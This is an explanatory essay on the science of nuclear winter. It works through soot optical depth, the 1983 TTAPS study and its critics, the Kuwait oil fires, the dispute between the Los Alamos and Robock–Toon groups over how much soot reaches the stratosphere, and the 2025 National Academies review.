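Scientists count the smoke in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million metric tons, or 10¹² grams. The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. If 5 Tg of soot spread evenly over the globe, each square metre would have 5 × 10¹² ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴, or about 0.01 grams, above it. Multiplying by 7 gives an optical depth of 0.07. The same steps for 20 and 150 Tg give these results:

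| Soot | Soot per square metre | Optical depth | Light getting through, Sun overhead | Light getting through, average Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 0.01 g | 0.07 | 93% | 89% |
| 20 Tg | 0.04 g | 0.27 | 76% | 62% |
| 150 Tg | 0.29 g | 2.1 | 13% | 3% |

The last column allows for the longer, slanting path that sunlight takes through the soot because the Sun is seldom overhead. Turco and colleagues account for this by multiplying the optical depth by the square root of 3.

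The sums leave out several effects. For the first weeks nearly all the soot would be in the Northern Hemisphere, which would double the optical depth there. Soot particles also clump together as they age, which might reduce their absorption by up to 30%. The value of *k* matters most for the heaviest load. With 150 Tg of soot, 31% of a vertical beam would get through if *k* were 4 square metres per gram instead of 7, and only 5% if it were 10. For a 20 Tg injection, the hand calculation gives an optical depth of 0.27. As a rough check, Cheung and colleagues' climate model, which allows for rain removing the soot, gave 0.1 to 0.3 over most of the Northern Hemisphere in the first year.

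### The TTAPS study

The first group to calculate temperatures was Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose initials gave their study the name TTAPS. Sagan had studied dust storms on Mars, which warm the Martian air and cool the ground beneath. Pollack and Toon, at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked with him to apply the same physics to volcanoes on Earth. They usually calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements, Sagan (1983) wrote in the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*. Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years and, according to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, had helped build a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere while working on the extinction of the dinosaurs. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* in Physics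 Today.

The group's main paper, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), *Nuclear Winter*, appeared in *Science* in December 1983. The authors used a one-dimensional model, a single column of air like the one Chang and Duewer had used for ozone. It follows how heat and particles move up and down but has no winds, coastlines or seasons. They ran it once for a planet of land and once for a planet of ocean, with sunlight at its yearly average. In all they worked through some 50 cases. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, described five of them:

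| Case | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline war | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| 11. Attack on military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| 14. Attack on cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 16. Attack on military targets, "severe" assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| 17. Full war, "severe" assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

All the cooling in Cases 11 and 16 came from dust thrown up by ground-level explosions. Case 11 assumed no fires. Smoke caused much of the cooling in the other cases and nearly all of it in Case 14.

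In many of the larger wars, inland temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C, compared with a normal yearly average of about 13°C. In the baseline war and the 100-megaton attack on cities, average light across the hemisphere fell to a few per cent of normal. In Case 17 it fell to about 0.1%, too little for plants to photosynthesise. Temperatures took from months to a few years to recover, and Sagan did not expect a new ice age.

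Governments had exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere by 1963 without causing a nuclear winter, and Sagan gave two reasons. The tests were spread over many years, so the dust from one had time to settle before the next. They also took place over desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn. The second reason matters more for smoke. It also means that the tests could not be used to check the smoke calculations, though they had provided at least a weak check on the ozone calculations.

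### The 100-megaton threshold

The most surprising result was Case 14, in which a thousand warheads of 100 kilotons each, less than 1% of the world's arsenals by yield, burned the centres of 100 cities and caused cold and darkness almost as bad as the baseline war. Sagan concluded that there was a "very rough threshold" at a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 million tons of smoke released all at once, beyond which the effects would grow rapidly with more smoke instead of changing little. The *Science* paper put the threshold at about 100 megatons of explosive yield. Sagan therefore argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their current size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe.

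The attenuation formula contains no such threshold. Light falls smoothly as soot increases, and the first teragram blocks more of it than the hundredth. Cooling could still start slowly, because when the soot is thin, the warmed air sends extra infrared down to the ground, which partly makes up for the lost sunlight. Turco and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the loss of sunlight becomes the dominant effect at an optical depth of about 0.5, which takes some 18 Tg of soot over the Northern Hemisphere. But the change is gradual and depends on the mass of soot in the air, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of megatons.

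The figure of 100 megatons also depended on generous assumptions about how much smoke burning cities produce. In Case 14, every square metre of the burned area held 100 kilograms of fuel, and 3.3% of that fuel rose as smoke, compared with 1.1% in the inner cities of the baseline war. With the Case 14 values, producing 100 million tons of smoke would mean burning about 30,000 square kilometres of dense inner city, two and a half times as much as in the 5,000-megaton baseline war. The fires would consume about 3 billion tons of fuel, or 30% of all the burnable material that the same authors later counted in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries.

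Campaigners quickly took up the claim. In March 1984 the presidents of two Canadian groups, Science for Peace and Physicians for Social Responsibility, wrote to members of parliament that 100 megatons on cities could bring two months of frost, with temperatures as low as −23°C. They enclosed a summary, Science for Peace's *On Human Survival* (1984), which said that even a limited nuclear war might extinguish "possibly human life on this planet". Their letter described these predictions as well grounded in scientific fact.

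### Better models and milder cold

Sagan knew that the single-column model exaggerated the cold. Winds would bring warm air from the sea and carry smoke away, and preliminary estimates suggested that this would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of the rest of his essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects that would have made matters worse by keeping the smoke in the air for longer.

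Three-dimensional models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculate the winds between them, soon followed. In one of the first studies to use them, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson kept smoke with an optical depth of 3 over the northern middle latitudes for one to three weeks. Continental interiors dropped well below freezing within days, whatever the season. This confirmed the cooling mechanism, but the model did not let the smoke move or rain out. Later models let the winds carry the smoke and the rain remove it. Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos found in 1985 that sunlight heated the smoke, which lifted it and kept some of it above the rain.

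Estimates of the smoke were settling at around 100 million tonnes or somewhat more. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, now counted cities as well as forests and arrived at more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke. The 1985 National Academies committee used about 180 million tonnes for its main case, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone. The committee said the greatest weakness was that no global model could yet represent in detail how clouds remove particles from the air, which would determine how long the smoke lasted. Pittock and colleagues, for SCOPE in 1986, estimated that burning cities would produce about 100 million tonnes of sooty smoke. Smouldering fires could give off several hundred million tonnes of paler smoke, but this would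 tend to stay near the ground.

In the summer of 1986 Thompson and Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*, which had also published Sagan's essay. In their latest simulations, northern land cooled by about 10 to 15°C in summer, for weeks rather than months. They thought this was more like autumn than winter, and their position became known as "nuclear autumn". They saw no plausible threshold for severe effects and no real prospect of human extinction, but they warned that countries far from the war could still lose their harvests.

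Turco and colleagues answered in their 1990 review that Thompson and Schneider had started the smoke in their model lower than anyone else. Half of it started below 2.8 kilometres, while models of fire plumes put the midpoint at 4 to 6 kilometres. In simulations of a July war, rain did not remove 25 to 40% of the smoke when it started low, and up to 60% when it started higher. The remaining smoke stayed in the air for about a year.

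But by then the two sides differed less in their temperatures than in their language. For July, the newest three-dimensional models gave the following average cooling over land between 30° and 70° north, during the five days covered by each average:

| Optical depth of the smoke | Cooling |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5°C |
| 1 | 13°C |
| 3 | 22°C |

The middle figure is about what Thompson and Schneider had found. In winter, when there is little sunlight to lose, the cooling would be only several degrees. Turco and colleagues now expected midsummer cooling in the northern middle latitudes to average 10 to 20°C and reach 35°C in places. They described their 1983 forecast as an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C, with 30 to 35°C only in the continental interiors. The 1983 paper had allowed for the moderating effect of the sea, but the extreme cold it forecast for the interiors had become famous.

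In 1990 they estimated that a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 105 teragrams (Tg) of soot, with a range from 20 to 290. They multiplied the mass of each fuel that would burn by the share of it that turns to soot. Wood contributed 40 Tg, oil and its products 36, plastics 16 and asphalt roofing 12.5. Forests and other vegetation, which Crutzen and Birks had considered first, contributed less than 0.5 Tg because burning vegetation makes little soot. Assuming that a fifth of the soot would rain out at once, they estimated an average optical depth of 2.3 over the Northern Hemisphere, with a range from 0.24 to 10.4. Even the lowest value would cut sunlight by about 35%.

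They took comfort from how little the totals had changed since 1983, but explained in a note that the first study's errors had largely cancelled out. It had overestimated the amount of fuel by a factor of two to three, underestimated the share that became soot by a factor of about five, and overestimated how much would rain out at once by a factor of about two. The similar totals are some evidence that the 1983 conclusion was not far wrong, but they are poor evidence that the 1983 team had good estimates of the quantities it was multiplying.

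The authors kept a weaker version of the 100-megaton case, now writing that 100 megatons aimed deliberately at cities could ignite up to half of the fuel concentrated in the major commercial and industrial centres and produce an optical depth of about 1. In the new models, that would cause an average summer cooling of about 13°C, which is enough to ruin harvests but would not bring temperatures near −23°C.

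### Teller, Singer and Seitz

Edward Teller, the physicist who was the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, had written in 1947 that a future atomic war might endanger the survival of man, and Sagan put the sentence at the head of his essay. In *Nature* in 1984, however, Teller argued that scientists knew too little about how much smoke the fires would produce and how fast moisture in the air would wash it out. He did not rule out severe cooling, but he objected to using speculation about the end of life on Earth to argue for particular policies.

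Teller's point about water concerned the weakest part of the physics, as the National Academies committee confirmed the following year. Experiments on soot provided the best reply, though only a partial one. Rain forms when water condenses on particles, and fresh soot repels water. In laboratory tests, 25 to 75% of wood-smoke particles could seed cloud droplets, but only about 1% of soot particles from burning kerosene could. A fire also fills its cloud with so many particles that the water spreads out into droplets too small to fall as rain. For these reasons, Turco and colleagues lowered their estimate of how much smoke would be removed immediately from 25–50% to 10–25%. They acknowledged evidence that soot from crude oil might take up water more easily, and in one simulation, on assumptions they thought unrealistic, nearly 60% of the smoke was removed.

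S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, argued in the same issue of *Nature* that the smoke might trap so much infrared that the ground would warm instead of cooling. In models of thick smoke, soot's weak absorption of infrared can delay the cooling but cannot prevent it. His argument has some support for thin smoke. Cheung and colleagues found that 12 Tg of soot released in January made the world about 0.4°C warmer in the first summer, before years of mild cooling. With 24 Tg, the summer warming disappeared. These results come from a single model with a coarse stratosphere, and other models still need to confirm the effect.

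In *The National Interest* in 1986, the scientist and writer Russell Seitz made the most cutting attack. He ridiculed the 1983 model as a featureless, dry billiard ball under a weak Sun that never set. This was an unkind but fair description of the model behind the 1983 temperature estimates. By 1986, however, three-dimensional models with oceans, winds and, in some cases, day and night had already replaced that single-column model. The cooling was smaller in the newer models, but it did not disappear in any of them.

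Seitz and others also objected to how the scientists had announced their results. The TTAPS group had shown its findings to nearly 100 scientists at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. It presented them to the press in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, when Sagan's article in *Parade* also came out. The paper in *Science* followed seven weeks later. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Porter, who had worked on the publicity, thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because journalists whom the army had kept away from the fighting came home needing another story.

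None of this changes the calculations, but it does affect how far the public should have relied on them, because for those seven weeks other scientists could not check in a journal what newspaper readers were being told. Sagan opened his essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. The predicted cooling of the ground under thick soot met that standard, but the threshold did not, and most of his case for deep cuts in the arsenals depended on it.

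Congress ordered the Department of Defense to review the research. The department concluded in 1985 that the possibility of such effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it thought meant maintaining deterrence. It rejected the hope that fear of a ruined climate would itself restrain the Soviet leadership, and complained that Soviet scientists had so far mostly repeated American results and used them for propaganda. Scouras and colleagues think interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended. They also blame the mixture of science and politics, the lack of practical remedies and the unresolved uncertainties.

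### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Before most were alight, Sagan warned on American television that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. On the same programme, Singer expected the smoke to stay low and rain out within days.

Singer was right. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew research aircraft through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it blocked 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf region but probably had no significant effect on the world's climate. The fires gave off less smoke than expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high and soon left the air. Sagan later acknowledged that his forecast for Asia had been wrong.

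The fires are a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. They produced about 3,400 tons of soot a day, or less than 1 Tg over the months they burned, whereas Turco and colleagues expected a full nuclear war to produce 105 Tg within a short time. The wells also burned as hundreds of separate fires, not as one large fire that could drive a single column of smoke upwards. The ground did cool where the smoke was thick, as the theory predicts.

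The Kuwaiti oil fires did, however, provide a check on one number in the 1990 estimate, the share of burning oil that becomes soot. The wells were burning about 4.6 million barrels a day, or some 630,000 tons, and only about 0.5% of this became soot. Turco and colleagues had assumed 6%, with 3% as the lowest plausible value. If all the oil in the war they modelled burned as cleanly as the Kuwaiti wells, their estimate of 105 Tg would fall to about 72 Tg. The true correction is probably smaller, because oil in a burning storage tank gets less air than oil spraying from a well and so makes more soot. The fires also showed that sunlight does not always lift sooty smoke to the stratosphere. Whether it would do so above a burning city depends on how much fuel the city contains and how intensely it burns.

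## How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The soot load of a war is the mass of soot that gets into the upper troposphere and the stratosphere, above most of the rain. Nobody has measured one, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki burned before satellites or research aircraft could follow the smoke. Scientists therefore have to calculate the soot load from the factors that determine it.

The National Academies committee used a formula that Seiler and Crutzen had devised in 1980 for burning forests. It is the product of the area burned, the mass of fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel that burns and the mass of soot that each kilogram gives off. A nuclear war adds one factor at each end:

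soot load = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel load × share burned × soot per kilogram × share that escapes the rain

### A worked example with 100 small weapons

In the best-known case, from 2007, Brian Toon of the TTAPS group, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues considered a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons over the other's cities. They calculated that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere.

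The high column of the table below reproduces that result using values close to the original ones. The low column uses values with some support from measurements or past fires.

| Factor | High | Low | Reason for the low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fires | 100 | 50 | Some explosions would not start one |
| Area of each fire | 13 km² | 7 km² | Average of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Fuel load | 240 kg/m² | 20 kg/m² | Upper end of the average for US cities |
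| Share of fuel burned | 100% | 50% | Toon's value for fires that are not firestorms |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 8 g | Measurements of burning buildings |
| Share that escapes the rain | 80% | 25% | Australian wildfires of 2019–20 |
| Soot load | 5 Tg | 0.007 Tg | |

In the high case, the fires cover 1,300 square kilometres and burn 312 million tonnes of fuel. They produce 6.2 Tg of soot, of which 5 Tg remain after a fifth rains out. In the low case, the fires burn 3.5 million tonnes of fuel and produce 0.028 Tg of soot, a quarter of which rises above the rain.

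The two answers differ by a factor of about 700. Fuel load accounts for a factor of 12. The other five values each differ by a factor of two to three, which together makes a factor of about 60. Smaller disagreements also compound, so lowering each of the six values in the high column by a third would reduce the result from 5 Tg to 0.44 Tg.

The six factors depend on each other, so all six are more likely to be low at once than if they were independent. A city with little to burn makes weaker fires, which consume a smaller share of the fuel and don't send their smoke as high. High values also tend to occur together.

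Producing 5 Tg of soot requires a fuel load of 240 kilograms per square metre if the other high values are right. Toon's group estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes of burnable material per person, so a district would reach that load at about 22,000 people per square kilometre, roughly the density of Mumbai. A German fire chief put Hamburg's fuel load before its 1943 firestorm at 156 kilograms per square metre.

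Indian buildings seem to hold much less. A survey of 35 residential buildings in the city of Kanpur in 1991 and 1992 found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor, including the structure. To reach 240 kilograms per square metre of ground, a district would need eight square metres of floor for every square metre of ground, streets included. Shops, warehouses, vehicles and fuel tanks would add fuel, and homes contain more plastic now than in 1992, but these additions would have to be large to make up the difference. Five teragrams therefore looks closer to the top of the range for 100 weapons of this size than to the middle.

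The value of 20 grams of soot per kilogram is also high. The National Academies committee pointed out that it is 2.6 times the figure that Holder and colleagues recommended in 2023 for burning buildings, and about 40 times the average for forest fires. Oil could raise the average for a city with refineries or large storage tanks. Two estimates for oil burned at sea after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill are 39 and 53 grams per kilogram, about ten times the figure for the Kuwaiti wells.

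### The Los Alamos study

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the same war and reached a very different result in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the smoke into a climate model. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could still remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

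They also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, as earlier researchers had done, and got a similar effect on temperature and rainfall. So the two camps disagreed mainly about whether the fires would put that much soot at that height.

Reisner's group at Los Alamos had no fuel data for Indian or Pakistani cities, so it used a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. The target was the area around the East Lake country club, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020). The fuel load was 9.1 kilograms per square metre across the whole simulated area, but Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen estimated only 1.4 kilograms within the target area. Toon and Bardeen also co-wrote the Redfern paper. Reisner's group could reply that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete and would not burn as Hiroshima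 did.

However, the group did not model how soot forms but assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which raised its estimate. The National Academies committee calculated that this amounts to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 50 times Toon's 20 grams. With Toon's figure, the same fires would have made about 0.07 Tg. Because the 3.7 Tg comes from very little fuel and an impossibly high soot yield, it does not confirm Toon's 5 Tg, although the two numbers are close.

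### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019. They argued that the simulated fires sent up too little soot because the fuel load was too low, the wind was too strong, the simulation was too short, and the model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered these criticisms in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

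They ran new simulations with heavier fuel loads. In one, with more than 700 kilograms per square metre, about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. Using 6% instead of the 80% in the high column of the table would reduce the soot load from 5 Tg to about 0.4 Tg. They said the wind speed near the ground had been 2.4 metres per second, below the 3.6 thought to prevent a firestorm. They agreed that the heat from condensing water needed more work.

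Robock's group had a good case that the simulation was too short. The original runs covered the first 40 minutes. The Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours, and Hiroshima followed a similar course. A 40-minute run could miss the hours when such a fire sends its smoke highest.

Robock and his co-authors also complained that they could not check the work, because the Los Alamos code and data were not easily available. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a contribution to a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, made the same complaint seven years later. Jehn also criticised the research on the other side. Few people work in the field, many of their studies rely on the same model output, and the Los Alamos group has accused Robock's group of making overly pessimistic assumptions.

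Some of the suspicion concerns motives. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argued that university scientists generally find severe effects and scientists at the weapons laboratories generally doubt them. The laboratories have an interest in weapons that a president could credibly use, while Robock and Toon have long argued that the climate effects make a first strike self-defeating. These interests are good reasons to ask for the code, but they are not evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

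The most useful study of fuel load came from a weapons laboratory, but its results partly support each side. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, Teller's old laboratory, simulated 100 fires with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kilograms per square metre, about the Los Alamos value, the soot stayed low, soon left the air and did not affect the average global climate. With 160 kilograms, about the Hamburg value, it reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface.

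Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, reviewed the dispute and traced the groups' opposite conclusions to their choice of fuel load and the way they decided how much soot to put into the climate model and at what height. Both choices depend on what kind of fire would follow a nuclear explosion over a crowded city.

Fuel does not fully explain the difference between the Los Alamos and Livermore results, because most of the soot in the Los Alamos simulations stayed low even with heavy fuel loads. The Los Alamos fire model used dry air, while the Livermore model used moist air.

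### Heat from condensing water

Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, two atmospheric scientists at Berkeley, examined this difference in 2022. The air around a fire gets about 6°C cooler with each kilometre of height, while a rising parcel of dry air expands and cools by about 10°C. A dry plume therefore loses about 4°C of its extra warmth with each kilometre it climbs, and it stops rising when it is no warmer than the surrounding air. To climb the 14 kilometres from the top of the surface layer to the tropical stratosphere, it would have to start nearly 60°C warmer than its surroundings.

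That estimate leaves out mixing with the surrounding air. A narrow plume takes in so much cold air as it rises that, above a fire one kilometre in radius, it would have to start about 300°C warmer to reach the stratosphere. In simulations by Tarshish and Romps, dry plumes from firestorms had less than half the warmth they needed. Plumes in moist air did reach the stratosphere, because water vapour condensed as they cooled and released heat that kept them rising.

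Other models gave similar results. When Wagman's group switched off the heat from condensation, the soot collected at about 8 kilometres instead of 15. Redfern and colleagues varied humidity, wind and the stability of the air in simulated fires 2 and 4 kilometres in radius, and found that moisture had the largest effect on how high the smoke rose. Faster winds kept it lower. Their fuel was logging debris at 13 kilograms per square metre, the densest available in the model, so their fires were closer to forest fires than to a burning city.

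Robock's group was therefore right to object to the dry air. However, water can also remove soot, because soot does not repel water for long. Within about a day, soot in wildfire smoke picks up a coating that attracts water, as the National Academies committee noted. Soot may escape the rain if it rises quickly, but probably not if it stays in the lower air for a few days. No one has measured how much soot from a nuclear fire would be lost this way.

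*Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, describes recent research that gives the fire's own heat the dominant role in how high the smoke rises. The two findings may be compatible, because the fire's heat drives the first part of the ascent and condensation adds heat higher up.

### Smoke from real wildfires

In August 2017, forest fires in the Pacific Northwest set off huge thunderstorms, called pyrocumulonimbus, that carried smoke into the stratosphere. A research aircraft happened to fly through the smoke, and instruments around the world tracked it for more than eight months, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate*.

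The Australian fires of 2019–20 were larger, and they provide the best available estimate of how much smoke a fire can send into the stratosphere. The National Academies committee compared satellite estimates of the smoke at the ground and in the stratosphere. The fires gave off about 7.5 Tg of fine particles, and three estimates of the amount in the stratosphere were 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg. The committee calculated that about 28% of the smoke got there, plus or minus 27 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. The share was probably higher for the most intense fires, because many of the others produced no thunderstorms.

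These fires also showed that sunlight lifts dark smoke once it is high enough, which the Kuwaiti oil fires had left uncertain. Between January and March 2020, part of the Australian smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres, although only about 2.5% of it was soot. The rest was mainly organic carbon, which is paler. Smoke from a burning city would contain more soot, though nobody knows how much more, and should therefore rise faster. Some climate modellers have assumed that the smoke would be pure soot, which rises fastest.

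The Australian fires still put little soot into the stratosphere compared with the amounts in dispute. If 1.1 Tg of smoke reached the stratosphere and 2.5% of it was soot, the soot load was about 0.03 Tg, less than a hundredth of Toon's 5 Tg. But 5 Tg is not an extraordinary amount of soot to produce, since the world's vegetation fires give off 1.9 or 3.9 Tg every year, by two estimates. That soot does not cause a nuclear winter, because nearly all of it stays low and rains out. To cause one, a nuclear war would have to put most of its soot far higher, and within a short time.

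### The National Academies study of 2025

Congress used the defence act for 2021 to request an independent review of the subject, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for it. In the first phase, the National Academies committee used classified information to examine how the government's computer models estimate the smoke from nuclear fires. In the second, it reviewed unclassified research. The committee, which published its report in June 2025, left out fallout, did no modelling of its own and did not estimate what any particular war would do to the climate.

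The four wars that the committee proposed for future modelling differ in their targets, yields and number of warheads. "Cities" here means urban areas of more than 100,000 people, including targets next to them.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Yields | Loosely based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000 | 400 | 100 kt to 1 Mt | The United States and Russia |
| Moderate | 400 | 180 | 100 kt to 1 Mt | The United States and China |
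| Regional | 150 | 20 | 20 kt | India and Pakistan |
| Limited | 1 | 0 | 20 kt | A single shot to show resolve |

The National Academies committee adopted the 1985 study's assumption that each side would fire about half of its weapons, for similar reasons. The enemy would destroy some weapons before launch, others would fail, and each side would hold some back and escalate in stages. The committee warned that the true number could be more than double its figures or less than half of them, and it assigned no probabilities to the four wars.

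At the launch of the National Academies study, committee members said that only larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects. Whether smaller wars would do so was "context dependent", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

The committee found large gaps in what scientists know about the fires. They do not know well how much fuel cities contain, and the amount varies greatly around the world. Existing models lack the detail to predict how fire would start and spread in a city after a nuclear explosion. The amounts of soot and organic carbon are "highly uncertain". The committee criticised both camps for their soot yields. It recommended that researchers test ranges of values and that government agencies support a systematic comparison of models. According to Jehn, no such comparison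 existed by February 2026.

Ross observed that the committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. That is understandable for the climate models, which give fairly similar results for the same amount of soot, but it left the main disagreement unresolved. The committee's own figures support a somewhat firmer judgement.

### Which targets would burn

In the regional scenario, only 20 of the 150 warheads explode in or next to cities, because the committee assumed that attackers would mostly aim at military targets, such as missile silos and bases, and that most of these lie outside cities. Even with all the high values from the first table, 20 city fires would send up about 1 Tg of soot. In the scenario from Toon's group, all 100 warheads are aimed at cities.

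The assumption may fail in a real war. Ports, airfields, command posts and arms factories are often in cities, and a government that had lost its own cities might retaliate against the enemy's. Redfern's group pointed out that the world's arsenals hold enough weapons to put more than ten on every American, Russian and Chinese city of more than 100,000 people. Whether anyone would do so depends on the decisions of a few leaders, which fire research cannot predict.

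In 2019 Toon and his colleagues also modelled a larger war, in which India and Pakistan explode 250 warheads of up to 100 kilotons, and estimated that it would produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot. Such a war would use about three-quarters of the two countries' combined stocks of some 330 warheads, whereas the committee thought it plausible that they would use half.

### Which cities would burn

A firestorm differs from other large fires in that its rising column of hot air pulls in wind from all sides. This wind keeps the fire from spreading but makes it burn nearly everything inside. In 1965 Rodden and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute listed four conditions for a firestorm: at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings alight at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel figure is their estimate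 for Hiroshima, the lowest fuel load at which they knew a firestorm had happened, so a city with less fuel might still have one.

The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most researchers assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee thought unlikely.

In 1979, before the nuclear winter debate began, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that some experts thought American and Soviet cities held too little burnable material for firestorms. A detailed count from 1991 supports this view for the United States. The averages were 13 kilograms per square metre for residential land, 24 for commercial land and 44 for industrial land, including the open space between buildings. Only the industrial figure is above the firestorm threshold. But an earlier estimate for city centres ranges from 234 to 625 kilograms per square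 metre, and the committee did not choose between the two estimates.

A city's terrain and layout also affect how much of it burns. The fire at Hiroshima covered about 11.4 square kilometres and the one at Nagasaki only about a quarter as much, although the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful. The usual explanations are that hills shielded parts of Nagasaki from the heat, that it had less to burn and that gaps in the city stopped the flames. Modern buildings could also block heat. In a simulation of a 10-kiloton explosion over San Francisco, Marrs and colleagues found in 2007 that buildings greatly reduced the area that received enough heat to start fires.

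Blast can weaken fires by burying fuel under collapsed concrete, which slows the burning. In the Los Alamos simulations, fires were much weaker when the buildings had turned to rubble. Blast can also start fires by breaking gas pipes and knocking over stoves. More than half of the fires in Hiroshima may have started this way rather than from the heat of the explosion.

Larger warheads cause heavy blast damage across a smaller share of the area they can set on fire, leaving more of that area standing to burn. According to the National Academies committee's figures, a 20-kiloton air burst can ignite materials up to about 2.1 kilometres away and causes heavy blast damage out to 0.76 kilometres, or 13% of the area at risk of fire. A 500-kiloton burst can ignite materials up to about 7.9 kilometres away and causes heavy damage out to 2.2 kilometres, or 8% of the area. The Los Alamos results for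 15-kiloton bombs may therefore understate how well a city would burn in a war between Russia and the United States, where the warheads would be larger.

### From 5 teragrams to 150

The other standard case in the research is a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. It is based on a 2008 scenario by Toon, Robock and Turco in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode over the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. That is more than twice as many warheads as in the committee's large scenario, and far more of them are aimed at cities.

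The soot-load product gives a rough idea of what 150 Tg would take. If the burning cities have 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about the firestorm threshold, and the other high values hold, each square metre sends 0.64 kilograms of soot into the upper air. Producing 150 Tg then requires about 234,000 square kilometres of burning city, nearly the area of the United Kingdom. The committee's figures for air bursts imply that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons could ignite about that much land if the areas they burned did not overlap. The fires would consume more than 9 billion tonnes of fuel, close to all the burnable material that Turco and colleagues had counted in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. The total is not impossible, because the scenario has more target countries and the world's cities have grown, but almost every warhead would have to ignite a part of a city that no other warhead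 had burned.

In the committee's large scenario, the 400 warheads in or next to cities could ignite about 38,000 square kilometres. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre and high values for the share burned, the soot yield and the share of soot that escapes the rain, the fires would put about 24 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. With 20 kilograms and low values, they would put less than 1 Tg there. Even with the high values, reaching 150 Tg from that area would take an average of about 240 kilograms per square metre. By Toon's rule of 11 tonnes of fuel per person, more than 800 million people would have to live there, far more than the combined population of Russia and the United States.

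These calculations leave out the 1,600 warheads aimed elsewhere, which would burn some industry as well as forest and grassland, which yield little soot. The larger uncertainty is where the warheads would go. If the attackers aimed all 2,000 at cities, the explosions could ignite about 300,000 square kilometres, provided the cities covered that much land, and the total could exceed 150 Tg.

A war of the size and kind the committee considered plausible is therefore more likely to produce between a fraction of a teragram and a few tens of teragrams of soot than 150 Tg. The 150 Tg case represents a war in which both sides deliberately use most of their nuclear weapons to burn cities. Climate modellers still use it, along with the 5 Tg case, because using the same amounts of soot lets them compare results.

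## How far the climate would cool for a given amount of soot

Climate modellers usually choose a mass of soot, most often 5 or 150 Tg, put it into the upper air of a simulated Earth and calculate the weather for the next ten or twenty years. The mass of soot largely determines how cold the ground gets, and how long the soot stays up determines how long the cold lasts.

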